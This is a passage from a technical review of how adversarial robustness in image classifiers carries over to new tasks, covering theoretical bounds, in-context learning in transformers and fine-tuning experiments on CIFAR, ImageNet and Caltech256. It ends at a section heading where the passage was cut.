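Extending this to unseen images adds a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of images. Neither theorem depends on how the representation was trained. The sensitivity score needs no labels, so a developer can compute it before training the final layer.

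To see how tight the bounds are, the researchers took two robust models from RobustBench, one trained on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. They trained new final layers for CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene). The attack was PGD-20 with a limit of 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 model and 1/255 for the ImageNet model. The last column shows the second theorem's bound on the rise in loss divided by the measured rise.

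| Source and target | Robust accuracy | Images that meet the condition | Allowed rise in loss ÷ measured rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 42.2% | 13.4% | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | 56.2% | 10.1% | 24 |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image | 56.8% | 26.3% | 14 |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 16% | 0.1% | 14 |
| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 0% | 23 |
| ImageNet to Intel Image | 85.3% | 56.2% | 55 |

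Every image that met the condition survived the attack, but many others survived too. Even in the best case, the condition accounts for only about two-thirds of the robust images. (A repeat with the CIFAR-100 model gave shares of 11.3%, 4.6% and 27.1%, so the figures in the third column are not very stable either.)

The bound on the loss is even looser. In the first row it allows a rise of 8.6, while the measured rise was 0.74. A ten-class model that guesses at random has a loss of about 2.3, so the bound doesn't rule out a model that does worse than guessing.

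The theorem also requires the largest possible movement of the representation. PGD may not find this maximum, so meeting the condition in these tests does not prove that an image is robust.

The sensitivity score is more useful as a warning. For the ImageNet model it was 1.27 on ImageNet itself, 2.75 on Intel Image, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, and robust accuracy on the three new datasets fell as the score rose. But the score is only a rough guide. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images to 128 pixels a side instead of 256 raised robust accuracy from 16% to 57%, while it lowered the score only from 15.7 to 12.7.

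The second theorem also suggests keeping the final layer's weights small. With a penalty on their size, the rise in loss from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 fell from 0.74 to 0.46. But a smaller rise doesn't necessarily mean a more robust classifier, because scaling down all the final layer's weights can shrink the rise without changing any predictions.

### Two data distributions that lie close together

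Linear probing changes the task, whereas a developer who trains on computer-generated images keeps the same task but tests on images from a different source. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) bounds how much robustness a classifier can lose when the source of the images changes.

They measure robustness by distance. The average robustness of a classifier h on a distribution D is the average distance from an input to the nearest point that h labels wrongly:

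$$\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{h(x')\ne y} d(x,x')\Big]$$

An input that h already gets wrong counts as zero.

The other quantity is the conditional Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. For one class, imagine pairing every real image with a generated image of that class, so as to make the average distance within pairs as small as possible. That smallest average is the Wasserstein distance for the class, and the conditional version averages it over the classes. If the classes are equally common in both distributions, then for every classifier

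$$|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)| \;\le\; \text{conditional Wasserstein distance}$$

where D̃ is the distribution of generated images.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. If a generated image is at distance r from the nearest wrongly labelled point, and its real partner is at distance s from the generated image, then the real image is at most r + s from that point. The same argument holds with the two images swapped, so their robustness differs by at most s. Averaging this bound over the best pairing gives the theorem.

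As a small example, suppose the inputs are single numbers and the classifier puts those below 5 in class A and the rest in class B. The real inputs are 1 and 2 for class A and 8 and 9 for class B, all equally likely. Their distances to the boundary are 4, 3, 3 and 4, so the average robustness is 3.5. A generator produces 2 and 3 for class A and 7 and 8 for class B. Each input has moved by 1, so the conditional Wasserstein distance is 1, and the average robustness also falls by 1, to 2.5. If the generator had produced 9 and 10 for class B instead, the average robustness would still be 3.5. Because the Wasserstein distance is 1 in both cases, the theorem has to allow for the worse one.

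With images, small errors add up over thousands of pixel values. Suppose the values in a class are independent Gaussians, and a generator gets every average right but makes every standard deviation 0.01 too large. For CIFAR images, which have 3,072 values each, the Euclidean Wasserstein distance between the real and generated distributions is about 0.01 × √3,072, or 0.55. A classifier with an average robustness of 0.5 on the generated images would have no guaranteed robustness on real ones. For comparison, Sehwag and colleagues used a Euclidean attack limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

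A guarantee about average distance also doesn't guarantee robust accuracy. If half the inputs are at distance 4 from an error and the other half are at distance 0, the average is 2, the same as when every input is at distance 2. Against an attacker who can move an input by 1, robust accuracy is 50% in the first case and 100% in the second.

#### Experiments with generated images

Robustness on real data is at least the robustness on the generated training images, minus one penalty for overfitting to those images and another for the difference between the generated and real distributions. The theorem covers only the penalty for the difference between distributions, which a better generator reduces. Generating more images reduces the overfitting penalty.

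Sehwag and colleagues compared seven generators by adversarially training a ResNet-18 on one million images from each, with no real images, and testing each network on real CIFAR-10 photographs. One generator, DDPM, is a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step. The other six are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

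| Generator | Robust accuracy on real images | FID | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 53.1% | 3.17 | 0.06 |
| StyleGAN | 45.0% | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5% | 12.96 | 1.09 |
| E2GAN | 39.6% | 11.26 | 1.19 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7% | 4.30 | 1.30 |
| NDA | 33.4% | 12.61 | 1.43 |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4% | 4.61 | 1.55 |

Training on the 50,000 real images gave 48.7%, so training on a million DDPM images worked better. The DDPM images must have helped more by reducing overfitting than they hurt by not matching the real data.

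The researchers use ARC in place of the Wasserstein distance, which is hard to compute from samples. They train a network to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker alters both by up to ε. Without an attacker, even a small network tells them apart almost perfectly for every generator. As ε grows, the network's accuracy falls towards 50%, and it falls sooner if the two distributions are close. ARC adds up how far the accuracy exceeds 50% across all values of ε.

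ARC ranked all seven generators correctly, while FID, the usual measure of image quality, did not. DiffBigGAN has a much better FID than WGAN-ALP but produced a far less robust classifier. The scaling laws of Bartoldson and colleagues use FID to measure the quality of training images, so they may not hold across very different kinds of generators. ARC's perfect ranking is partly luck, since the last three generators are within 1.3 points of each other. The ideal ARC also gives only a lower bound on the theorem's conditional Wasserstein distance, which is always at least four times as large. A large ARC therefore shows that two distributions are far apart, but a small one does not prove that they are close.

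In practice, developers would train on real and generated images together. Adding DDPM images raised a WideResNet-34-10's robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 53.1% to 60.6%, and its clean accuracy from 84.9% to 87.0%. An earlier method that used extra real photographs had reached 59.53% robust accuracy. The mixed batches doubled the training time, but the extra computation can't explain the gain, because adding StyleGAN images instead gave only 52.5%. Certified accuracy, which no stronger attack can lower, was 66.2% at a Euclidean limit of 110/255, compared with 58.6% for the baseline.

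The gains were smaller on other datasets. Robust accuracy rose from 27.8% to 31.2% on CIFAR-100, from 60.2% to 63.4% on CelebA (photographs of celebrities), and only from 28.1% to 28.4% on a 64-pixel version of ImageNet.

### Hidden units that respond to one feature each

The bound for linear probing is useful only if attacks can't move the representation far, and it doesn't explain why adversarial training would produce such a representation. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation in the case of a small network and artificial data.

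The inputs follow a sparse coding model. There are d possible features, and each input contains only about k of them, with k much smaller than d. The network receives a rotated version of the features with a little noise added. The correct answer depends on a weighted sum of the features.

The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the input and passes it on if its size exceeds a threshold, and otherwise outputs zero. The threshold blocks noise and can also block an attack. Suppose one unit responds to both stripes and wheels. An input with stripes switches the unit on, and an attacker can then push the input slightly in the wheels direction. The unit passes this push on to the output, although the input contains no wheels. If stripes and wheels have separate units, the wheels unit stays off because a small push can't reach the threshold, so the attacker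 can act only through features that are present in the input.

The damage an attack does is roughly proportional to the Euclidean length of the vector of exposed weights. If 100 features are present, each with a weight of 1, and every unit responds to a single feature, this length is √100 = 10. If every unit mixes nine features, the same input exposes up to 900 weights, so the length is up to √900 = 30 and the attack does up to three times as much damage.

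Xing and colleagues show that many networks come close to the lowest possible clean loss, including networks full of units that respond to several features, so ordinary training need not separate the features. When the adversarial loss is close to its minimum, however, almost every unit responds to just one feature, and the clean loss is slightly above its minimum. Allen-Zhu and Li described this effect, called feature purification, in 2020 by following one optimiser through training. Xing and colleagues' result concerns the best solution, whichever optimiser finds it.

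Purification also occurs in contrastive learning, where the network learns without class labels to tell whether two inputs are views of the same object. Only attacks on unrelated pairs separate the features, and the loss on matching pairs hardly changes under attack.

For a new task, the developer keeps the hidden units and trains a new output layer on clean data. This layer only reweights units that each respond to a single feature, so an attacker still cannot exploit features absent from an input. Clean training is therefore enough to make the model robust on the new task.

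That conclusion assumes perfectly purified units, but the pretraining theorem still allows a small share of mixed ones. It also assumes that the new task uses the same features. The proof covers only networks in which each unit responds about equally strongly to all of its features, and the output layer stays fixed or follows a set formula during pretraining. The attack must also be too small to switch units on or off, and a stronger one would defeat the mechanism. The theory gives a plausible reason for robustness to carry over, but it can't predict how much would carry over in a deep network trained on photographs.

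### Learning a new task from examples in the prompt

A transformer, the type of network behind language models, can learn a new task from a few labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. If it preserved robustness, a new task would need no training, adversarial or otherwise. *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) proves a first result of this kind for a one-layer transformer with linear attention, which omits the usual softmax step.

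The prompt contains N clean labelled examples, each a list of d numbers, followed by one unlabelled query. The attacker may change every number in the query by up to ε but can't change the examples. Pretraining uses d tasks. In each task, a different coordinate equals the label (+1 or −1), and the others correlate only weakly with the label. The model therefore has to use the examples to identify which coordinate equals the label.

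A model that minimises the ordinary pretraining loss adds up all the coordinates of the query with equal weight, and the examples affect only the scale of the result. A model that minimises the adversarial pretraining loss, with a suitable ε, weights each coordinate by how strongly it correlates with the label in the examples.

Suppose a task has 100 weak coordinates of size 1 and one strong coordinate of size 20, and the attacker may change each coordinate by 2.

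- With equal weights, the score for the correct class is 20 + 100 = 120. The attack can lower it by 2 × 101 = 202, so the model fails.
- With weights equal to the sizes, the score is 20 × 20 + 100 × 1 = 500. The attack can lower it by 2 × (20 + 100) = 240, so the prediction survives.

In this example, the equal-weight model fails with more than 18 weak coordinates, and the other model fails with more than 360. Kumano and colleagues give rough thresholds of 20 and 400 weak coordinates per strong one when the strong ones are 20 times as large as the weak ones. Their theorem covers new tasks with any number of strong, weak and irrelevant coordinates, under some conditions on how these vary together.

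If weak coordinates outnumber strong ones by too much, pretraining against a strong enough attack sets all the weights to zero, and the model gives the same output for every input. A robust rule still exists for the pretraining tasks, since the sign of the largest coordinate is always the right answer for ε up to ½, but a single linear layer can't express that rule.

#### The multilayer result

The single-layer theorem bounds the average score under attack, but a positive average doesn't guarantee that most predictions are right. Kumano (2026) gives a stronger result about the error rate in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*.

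Each task now has two classes, which are Gaussian clouds with opposite means. All tasks share one mean vector μ and one covariance matrix Σ, but each task applies its own random rotation to the clouds. The attacker may move the query by a limited Euclidean distance. The benchmark is the robust Bayes error, the lowest error under attack that any classifier could achieve with full knowledge of the task.

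Before the rotation, the best robust classifier has the weights

$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the attack limit. Take two independent features with means 1 and 0.1 and variances 1 and 0.01. Without an attacker, the weights are 1/1 = 1 and 0.1/0.01 = 10. Each feature then adds 1 to the score on average, so the classifier relies on both equally. With an attack limit of about 0.51, τ equals 1, and the weights become 0.5 and 0.099. The first feature now adds 0.5 on average and the second only about 0.01, so the classifier relies almost entirely on the first, which is harder for the attacker to cancel.

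The transformer has to work out these weights from the examples. Each layer can multiply by the covariance of the examples once more, and a combination of enough such products reproduces the inverse in the formula. If the features are independent and all carry some signal, as many layers as there are different variances are enough. With T pretraining tasks and N examples in the prompt, the error under attack exceeds the best possible error by at most a constant times

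$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{1}{N}$$

with high probability. The excess vanishes only if both numbers grow. After ordinary pretraining it never vanishes, even with unlimited tasks and examples, unless the problem is so simple that one layer would do.

In a simulation with 100 dimensions, a ten-layer model came very close to the robust Bayes error after adversarial pretraining on 40,000 tasks, with 100,000 examples per prompt. These models respond linearly to the query, so Kumano could compute the worst attack exactly, and gradient masking can't have inflated the results.

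Tests on real images are less convincing. The table's first three rows are for the single-layer model, and the last two are for six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention. The transformers received a compressed version of each image and had to classify images from pairs of classes absent from pretraining.

| Dataset | Ordinary pretraining, clean / robust | Adversarial pretraining, clean / robust |
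|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94% / 4% | 93% / 72% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91% / 20% | 89% / 62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 68% / 21% | 64% / 34% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 77.4% / 27.6% | 67.0% / 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | 78.0% / 23.8% | 74.6% / 62.4% |

Adversarial pretraining helps in every row. But every task has two classes, so a model that always gave the same answer would have 50% robust accuracy. The single-layer model is well below 50% on CIFAR-10, and the six-layer model is barely above it on Tiny ImageNet. Some of this weakness is due to the fairly large attack limits (0.1 per pixel on CIFAR-10, about three times the usual 8/255).

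#### Costs that remain

Both papers identify two difficulties, one of which is lower clean accuracy. Suppose the strong feature is right 90% of the time and the many weak ones are always right. A model that adds up all the features can always be correct on clean data, while a model that relies on the strong feature alone is wrong 10% of the time. Kumano proves that in the Gaussian setting, clean accuracy can remain lower even with unlimited data.

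The robust model also needs more examples in the prompt. To come equally close to the best possible error, ordinary prediction needs one example and robust prediction needs a number proportional to √d. Schmidt and colleagues found the same √d factor for training data. In-context learning therefore still needs the extra data, although it avoids a new training run.

The "unseen" tasks in the multilayer theorem are also quite similar to the old ones, differing only by a rotation, whereas a real new task would usually have different means and variances. Kumano discloses that generative AI tools supplied critical ingredients of the proofs, and reports checking all of them independently. Neither paper tests the idea at the scale of a modern pretrained model. Kumano and colleagues expect large companies to pay for adversarial pretraining and recover the money through licences or usage fees.

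### Why full fine-tuning falls outside the theorems

All these results keep some part of the model fixed. Linear probing and the sparse-coding result freeze the representation, and in-context learning changes no weights. The Wasserstein bound compares one unchanged classifier on two distributions and is useful only if the two distributions are close.

Full fine-tuning changes the representation. The inequalities for a linear final layer still hold afterwards, but only with the new representation, so a sensitivity score computed before fine-tuning no longer guarantees anything. When Nern and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the CIFAR-100 model on CIFAR-10, the score rose from 0.98 to 8.93, but fine-tuning the ImageNet model on Fashion-MNIST lowered the score from 53.2 to 9.0.

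## Experiments that move a robust model to a new dataset

The theorems don't cover full fine-tuning, so evidence on fully fine-tuned models must come from experiments. Most of these experiments fine-tune a model trained on ImageNet on a smaller target dataset and then attack the result. The outcome depends on whether the source model is robust, whether fine-tuning uses clean or attacked images, and how much of the model the fine-tuning changes.

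### Clean accuracy on the new task

Robust ImageNet models can be better starting points than ordinary ones, even for developers who don't expect attacks. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, by Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, compared the two kinds of model on 12 target datasets, using clean images for both fine-tuning and testing. With linear probing, the best robust model beat the best ordinary one on 11 of the 12, including CIFAR-10, where the accuracies were 95.53% and 81.31%. With full fine-tuning, robust models won on 10 of the 12, usually by about one percentage point. Utrera and colleagues also reported better clean accuracy from robust source models in 2020.

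The comparison slightly favours the robust models, because each of their scores is the best over several values of ε, and the ordinary models had no such setting to tune. The best value for CIFAR-10 was a Euclidean limit of 3, but most of the other datasets did better with limits about ten times smaller, so the most useful source models for those tasks were only slightly robust.

These results don't show that the fine-tuned models resist attacks. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) measured both clean and robust accuracy. After they fully fine-tuned a robust ImageNet model on clean CIFAR-10 images, its clean accuracy was 98.66%, almost exactly the best figure that Salman and colleagues report, but its robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255 was 0.92%.

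### Freezing the robust layers

In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) made the first detailed study of how robustness survives retraining. They divided a robust WideResNet into 17 blocks, reset the last few to random values and retrained those on clean images from the same dataset. When they retrained only the final normalisation block and the final layer, robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 rose slightly, but it dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks. The robustness of these networks therefore depends on the earlier layers, and retraining those layers on clean images can destroy it.

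A robust CIFAR-100 model was then moved to CIFAR-10 by training only a new final layer on clean images. The two datasets have the same image size and a similar style but different classes. Robust accuracy was 17.70%, against 45.84% for a model adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy was 72.05%, against 87.25%. With a normally trained source model, robust accuracy was 0.00%. Some robustness therefore carried over without adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but less than half as much as direct adversarial training gave.

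Shafahi and colleagues describe two other results more favourably than the numbers justify. In one experiment, they took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with free training at a perturbation limit of 5/255, and retrained its final layer on clean CIFAR-10 images enlarged to ImageNet size. The model then had 22.66% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same limit, which they describe as most of the roughly 27% it had on ImageNet. But a random guess is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% of the time on ImageNet, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

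For the other, they split CIFAR-100 into two halves of 50 classes and trained a robust source model on one half. With a new final layer, the model reached 25.16% robust accuracy on the same half and 15.86% on the other half. The average, 20.51%, is close to the 22.76% reached by a model adversarially trained on all 100 classes. However, half of that average comes from classes the source model was trained on, and telling 50 classes apart is easier than telling 100 apart.

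They also tried replacing the single new layer with a network of up to five hidden layers, and accuracy under PGD rose with depth. Even with an ordinary source model, it rose from 0.00% with no hidden layer to 6.61% with five. This increase came from gradient masking, and a second attack, which used a loss less prone to masking, reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to 0.00% again. The models built on a robust source stayed robust under that attack.

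#### A penalty against forgetting

Freezing everything but the last layer costs clean accuracy because the representation cannot adapt. Shafahi and colleagues therefore let all the weights change but penalised changes in the representation:

$$\min_{w,\theta}\; L\big(z(x,\theta),\,y,\,w\big) + \lambda\,\big\|z(x,\theta)-z(x,\theta_r)\big\|_2$$

Here z is the representation, w is the final layer's weights, and θ_r is the fixed weights of the robust source model. The first term is the ordinary loss on a clean image from the new dataset. The second term grows as the new model's representation of that image moves away from the source model's. To save time, they computed the source model's representations once and stored them, and they trained only the final layer for the first half of the run.

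The table shows their results for CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10.

| Penalty strength λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| Frozen representation | 72.05% | 17.70% |

When the penalty has almost no weight, fine-tuning erases the robustness, as in the experiment by Hua and colleagues. At λ = 0.005 the model is as robust as the frozen one and has 7 points more clean accuracy. The penalty compares representations of clean images only, so it doesn't directly limit what an attack can do. It probably works because it keeps the weights near their robust starting point. No setting raised robust accuracy more than a point above the frozen model's, so the method preserves the source model's robustness but adds very little to it.

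Freezing layers was most useful when data was scarce. With very few CIFAR-100 images per class, training only a new final layer of the robust ImageNet model on clean images gave better clean and robust accuracy than adversarially fine-tuning the same model. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning gave more robustness. It also took about three times as long, which matches the operation count for a three-step attack.

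### Adversarial training on both datasets

Developers can also use attacked images in both stages. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a WideResNet on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then adversarially fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for only five epochs. Robust accuracy under a 20-step attack at 8/255 was 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and 33.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 45.8% and 24.3% for adversarial training from scratch. Clean accuracy hardly changed on either dataset.

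Robust models need many images, but the gain doesn't seem to come simply from seeing more of them. Pretraining on the same images without an attack did not give substantial robustness, and neither did pretraining against an attack that aims for one particular wrong class. The gain also doesn't seem to depend on overlap between the datasets. When the researchers removed 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 and repeated the experiment on a smaller network, robust accuracy fell by only 1.04 points.

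Adversarially training only the final layer reached 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly better than training a whole network from scratch. That is far above the 17.70% from the frozen CIFAR-100 model. This experiment used larger and more varied source data and also trained the final layer on attacked images, so comparing the two experiments doesn't show how much each change contributed.

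### How much of the model to change

The 2019 experiments used convolutional networks and two small target datasets. Hua and colleagues used two image transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B, and five target datasets. Their robust source models were adversarially trained on ImageNet with three PGD steps at 4/255. They compared full fine-tuning and linear probing with four parameter-efficient methods, which freeze most of the model and train only a small part of it or a few added parameters.

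The table gives clean and robust accuracy for the robust Swin-B after fine-tuning on clean or attacked images. The training attack was PGD-7 and the test attack was PGD-10, both at 8/255. Caltech256 contains photographs of objects in 257 categories and is fairly close to ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 images had to be enlarged and look quite different from ImageNet's.

| What the fine-tuning trains | CIFAR-10, clean images | CIFAR-10, attacked images | Caltech256, clean images | Caltech256, attacked images |
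|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights (full fine-tuning) | 98.66 / 0.92 | 93.02 / 59.12 | 87.89 / 0.16 | 77.35 / 49.13 |
| Small modules added to each layer (Adapter) | 98.68 / 4.26 | 90.23 / 55.70 | 87.35 / 3.90 | 80.24 / 52.73 |
| Compact corrections to attention weights (LoRA) | 98.49 / 13.51 | 90.02 / 56.88 | 87.24 / 1.49 | 77.02 / 50.25 |
| Bias terms, the constants added in each layer | 98.80 / 7.06 | 90.25 / 56.94 | 88.49 / 0.79 | 79.50 / 52.43 |
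| Extra input tokens in each layer (VPT) | 98.39 / 14.62 | 90.24 / 57.38 | 86.61 / 11.50 | 79.74 / 53.07 |
| Final layer only (linear probing) | 90.33 / 21.91 | 84.16 / 37.30 | 85.01 / 47.10 | 81.79 / 54.47 |

Training only a few weights does not by itself preserve robustness. When only the bias terms, a tiny share of the model, were trained on clean images, robust accuracy on Caltech256 fell to 0.79%. Linear probing on clean images reached 47.10%, which is 86% of what it reached when trained on attacked images. On CIFAR-10 it reached only 21.91%, and even with attacked images it was 22 points behind full fine-tuning. The ViT-B results are similar, though linear probing on clean images had a lower robust accuracy on Caltech256 (32.72%).

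These results fit the bound for linear layers, which limits the loss of robustness only while the representation stays fixed. A fixed representation is good enough if it already separates the new classes. Hua and colleagues gave developers a way to check this without running any attack, by measuring how far clean accuracy after linear probing falls short of clean accuracy after full fine-tuning. On Caltech256 the shortfall is (87.89 − 85.01)/87.89, or 3%, and adversarial linear probing was 11% more robust than adversarial full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10 the shortfall is 8%, and adversarial linear probing was 37% less robust.

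Over all five datasets, the correlation between the two relative differences was 0.896, but there is less evidence for it than the scatter plot suggests. The researchers trained 51 models and compared every linear probe with every fully fine-tuned model on the same dataset, so 11 CIFAR-10 models account for 30 of the points. Points from the same dataset also sit close together, and five datasets are a small basis for a general rule.

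#### PGD-10 flatters linear probing

Hua and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, which changes the ranking, most clearly on Stanford Dogs, a dataset of 120 dog breeds. All figures in this table are for adversarial fine-tuning of the robust Swin-B at 8/255, starting from a random final layer.

| Method | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 45.45% | 30.90% |
| VPT | 43.10% | 34.40% |
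| Bias terms | 42.75% | 35.90% |
| Adapter | 42.24% | 36.30% |
| LoRA | 39.24% | 32.40% |
| Full fine-tuning | 24.79% | 20.10% |

Linear probing drops from first place to fifth. AutoAttack also lowered its score by 7 to 11 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but lowered full fine-tuning's by only about 4. PGD-10 seems to miss more adversarial examples for linear probes than for other models. On Caltech256, the researchers used AutoAttack only at 4/255, where linear probing scored 65.7% and three of the parameter-efficient methods scored slightly higher. The claim that linear probing preserves robustness best after clean fine-tuning rests on PGD-10 results alone, although its 35-point lead on Caltech256 is unlikely to disappear entirely.

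The size of the attack also matters. On Stanford Dogs, linear probing scored highest under AutoAttack (73.50%) at a perturbation limit of 4/255, the same limit used to pretrain the source model. Linear probing mostly keeps whatever robustness the source model already has, so it does badly when the attack at test time is stronger than the one used in pretraining.

#### A better start for the last layer

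Before full fine-tuning, developers usually give the new final layer random weights. Early updates then change the representation to suit a layer that doesn't yet do anything useful. Hua and colleagues propose robust linear initialisation (RoLI), which has two stages:

1. Freeze the robust source model and train the final layer on attacked images.
2. Keep that layer, unfreeze the other weights that the chosen method trains, and continue on attacked images with a lower learning rate.

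With full fine-tuning, this raised average clean accuracy across the five datasets from 76.28% to 84.01%, and average robust accuracy under PGD-10 from 40.04% to 46.25%. Across four fine-tuning methods, the average gain was 3.88 points in clean accuracy and 2.44 points in robust accuracy.

Much of the improvement for full fine-tuning comes from Stanford Dogs, where robust accuracy rose by 20.78 points. The average gain on the other four datasets was 2.6 points. The final Stanford Dogs model has the same clean and AutoAttack accuracy as linear probing alone, so the second stage added almost nothing there. Stanford Dogs is a very easy case for a frozen ImageNet model because its photographs come from ImageNet.

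The first stage can use clean images instead, which is faster. On Caltech256, full fine-tuning then reached 52.85% robust accuracy, compared with 49.13% when starting with a random last layer and 55.42% with RoLI. On CIFAR-10, the choice made little difference (59.34%, 59.12% and 60.85%, in the same order).

### Clean fine-tuning of ordinary models

A larger study seems to contradict the finding about linear probing. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 231 models on clean images with seven methods: full fine-tuning, linear probing and five parameter-efficient methods. They measured robustness with PGD-15 at 1/255 on five datasets, including CIFAR-10 and photographs of 200 bird species.

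Each model was tested repeatedly during fine-tuning, and each method's best combinations of clean and robust accuracy were plotted as a curve. A larger area under the curve means a better trade-off. Linear probing had the smallest area on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Stanford Dogs. Training only the bias terms was best on the two CIFAR datasets, and Compacter, a smaller kind of adapter, was best on the other three.

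The difference arises because Li and colleagues started from a ViT without adversarial training, so its frozen representation had no trained robustness for linear probing to preserve. They also used an attack limit one eighth of the usual one. Their study therefore shows how clean fine-tuning changes the slight robustness of an ordinary model, but doesn't test whether robustness from adversarial training transfers.

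The study's most useful finding is that robust accuracy on Caltech256 rose to about 25% around step 400 and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy climbed to about 90%. If robust source models lose their robustness as gradually, stopping clean fine-tuning early could preserve some of it. The study leaves adversarially trained models to future work.

### Making an ordinary model robust during fine-tuning

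Most downloadable pretrained models are not robust. Adversarial fine-tuning can still make them robust, but the robustness then comes from the new training rather than the source model. Hua and colleagues compared robust and ordinary source models under the same adversarial fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning of Swin-B, the robust source scored 59.12% on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.79% for the ordinary source, and 49.13% on Caltech256, compared with 34.77%. For ViT-B on CIFAR-10, the robust source scored just over one percentage point higher.

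The gap was much wider when most of the weights stayed frozen. With only the bias terms trained, the ordinary Swin-B reached 35.02% on CIFAR-10 and 1.44% on Caltech256, while the robust one reached 56.94% and 52.43%. Training a few weights apparently can't make a fragile representation robust. Starting from CLIP, which was trained on far more data, didn't help either. Its ViT reached 45.26% on CIFAR-10 and 5.29% on Caltech256 after full fine-tuning.

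#### Raising ε gradually

Part of this gap comes from the training recipe. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, 2025) adversarially fine-tuned six ordinary models, two of them versions of CLIP, on five datasets. The classes included aircraft variants and car models, which require finer distinctions than most ImageNet classes. They trained all the weights for 50 epochs against a seven-step attack and tested with ten steps of APGD, the version of PGD used in AutoAttack.

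Many models hardly learned the new task when training used the full attack from the first epoch. At 4/255, an ordinary Swin ended with 7.70% clean accuracy on aircraft. Clean accuracy usually began to rise only after a long delay, around epoch 10 on Caltech256 and epoch 25 on cars. On aircraft it began to rise only after epoch 30, which left little time to learn. Longer delays went with worse final accuracy.

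Their remedy is to multiply the target limit by a factor that depends on the epoch t:

$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[2pt] 1 & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

They set T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37, so the first 12 epochs use clean images. For a target of 8/255, the factor at epoch 22 is 10/25 = 0.4, which gives a limit of 3.2/255. From epoch 37 on, the limit is the full 8/255. If the software skips the attack while the limit is zero, the run takes about 20% fewer operations than one with a seven-step attack throughout.

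At 8/255, the schedule improved robust accuracy in 28 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. At 4/255, the fixed limit gave higher robust accuracy in 9 of the 30, but always with lower clean accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues also averaged accuracy over all limits from zero to the target, and the schedule had the higher average in every case. This average includes clean accuracy as well as robustness, so it suits a developer who expects some inputs to be unaltered.

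They ran the same experiment on robust source models. The table shows clean and robust accuracy at 4/255 for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network.

| Source model and attack limit during fine-tuning | Aircraft | Caltech256 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fixed | 7.60 / 4.50 | 83.27 / 61.54 | 69.60 / 43.20 |
| Ordinary, scheduled | 78.40 / 38.00 | 89.41 / 61.45 | 88.90 / 57.70 |
| CLIP, scheduled | 81.70 / 50.70 | 81.19 / 52.68 | 90.90 / 74.10 |
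| Robust, fixed | 78.30 / 62.00 | 85.20 / 67.11 | 86.10 / 68.40 |
| Robust, scheduled | 80.20 / 49.70 | 87.92 / 66.89 | 88.40 / 63.90 |

The schedule closes the gap with the robust ImageNet model in clean accuracy but not in robustness, where the gap is still 24 points on aircraft and 6 on Caltech256. CLIP is an exception on cars, where it beats the robust model on both measures, so a robust source is not always the best one. Without the schedule, the same CLIP model had 1.60% robust accuracy on cars. The poor results Hua and colleagues got from CLIP may therefore be due to the fixed limit rather than to the model.

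For robust source models, the schedule lowers robust accuracy in all three columns. Clean training at the start probably destroys some of the robustness the model already had, as it did in the clean fine-tuning experiments.

#### Training 5% of the weights

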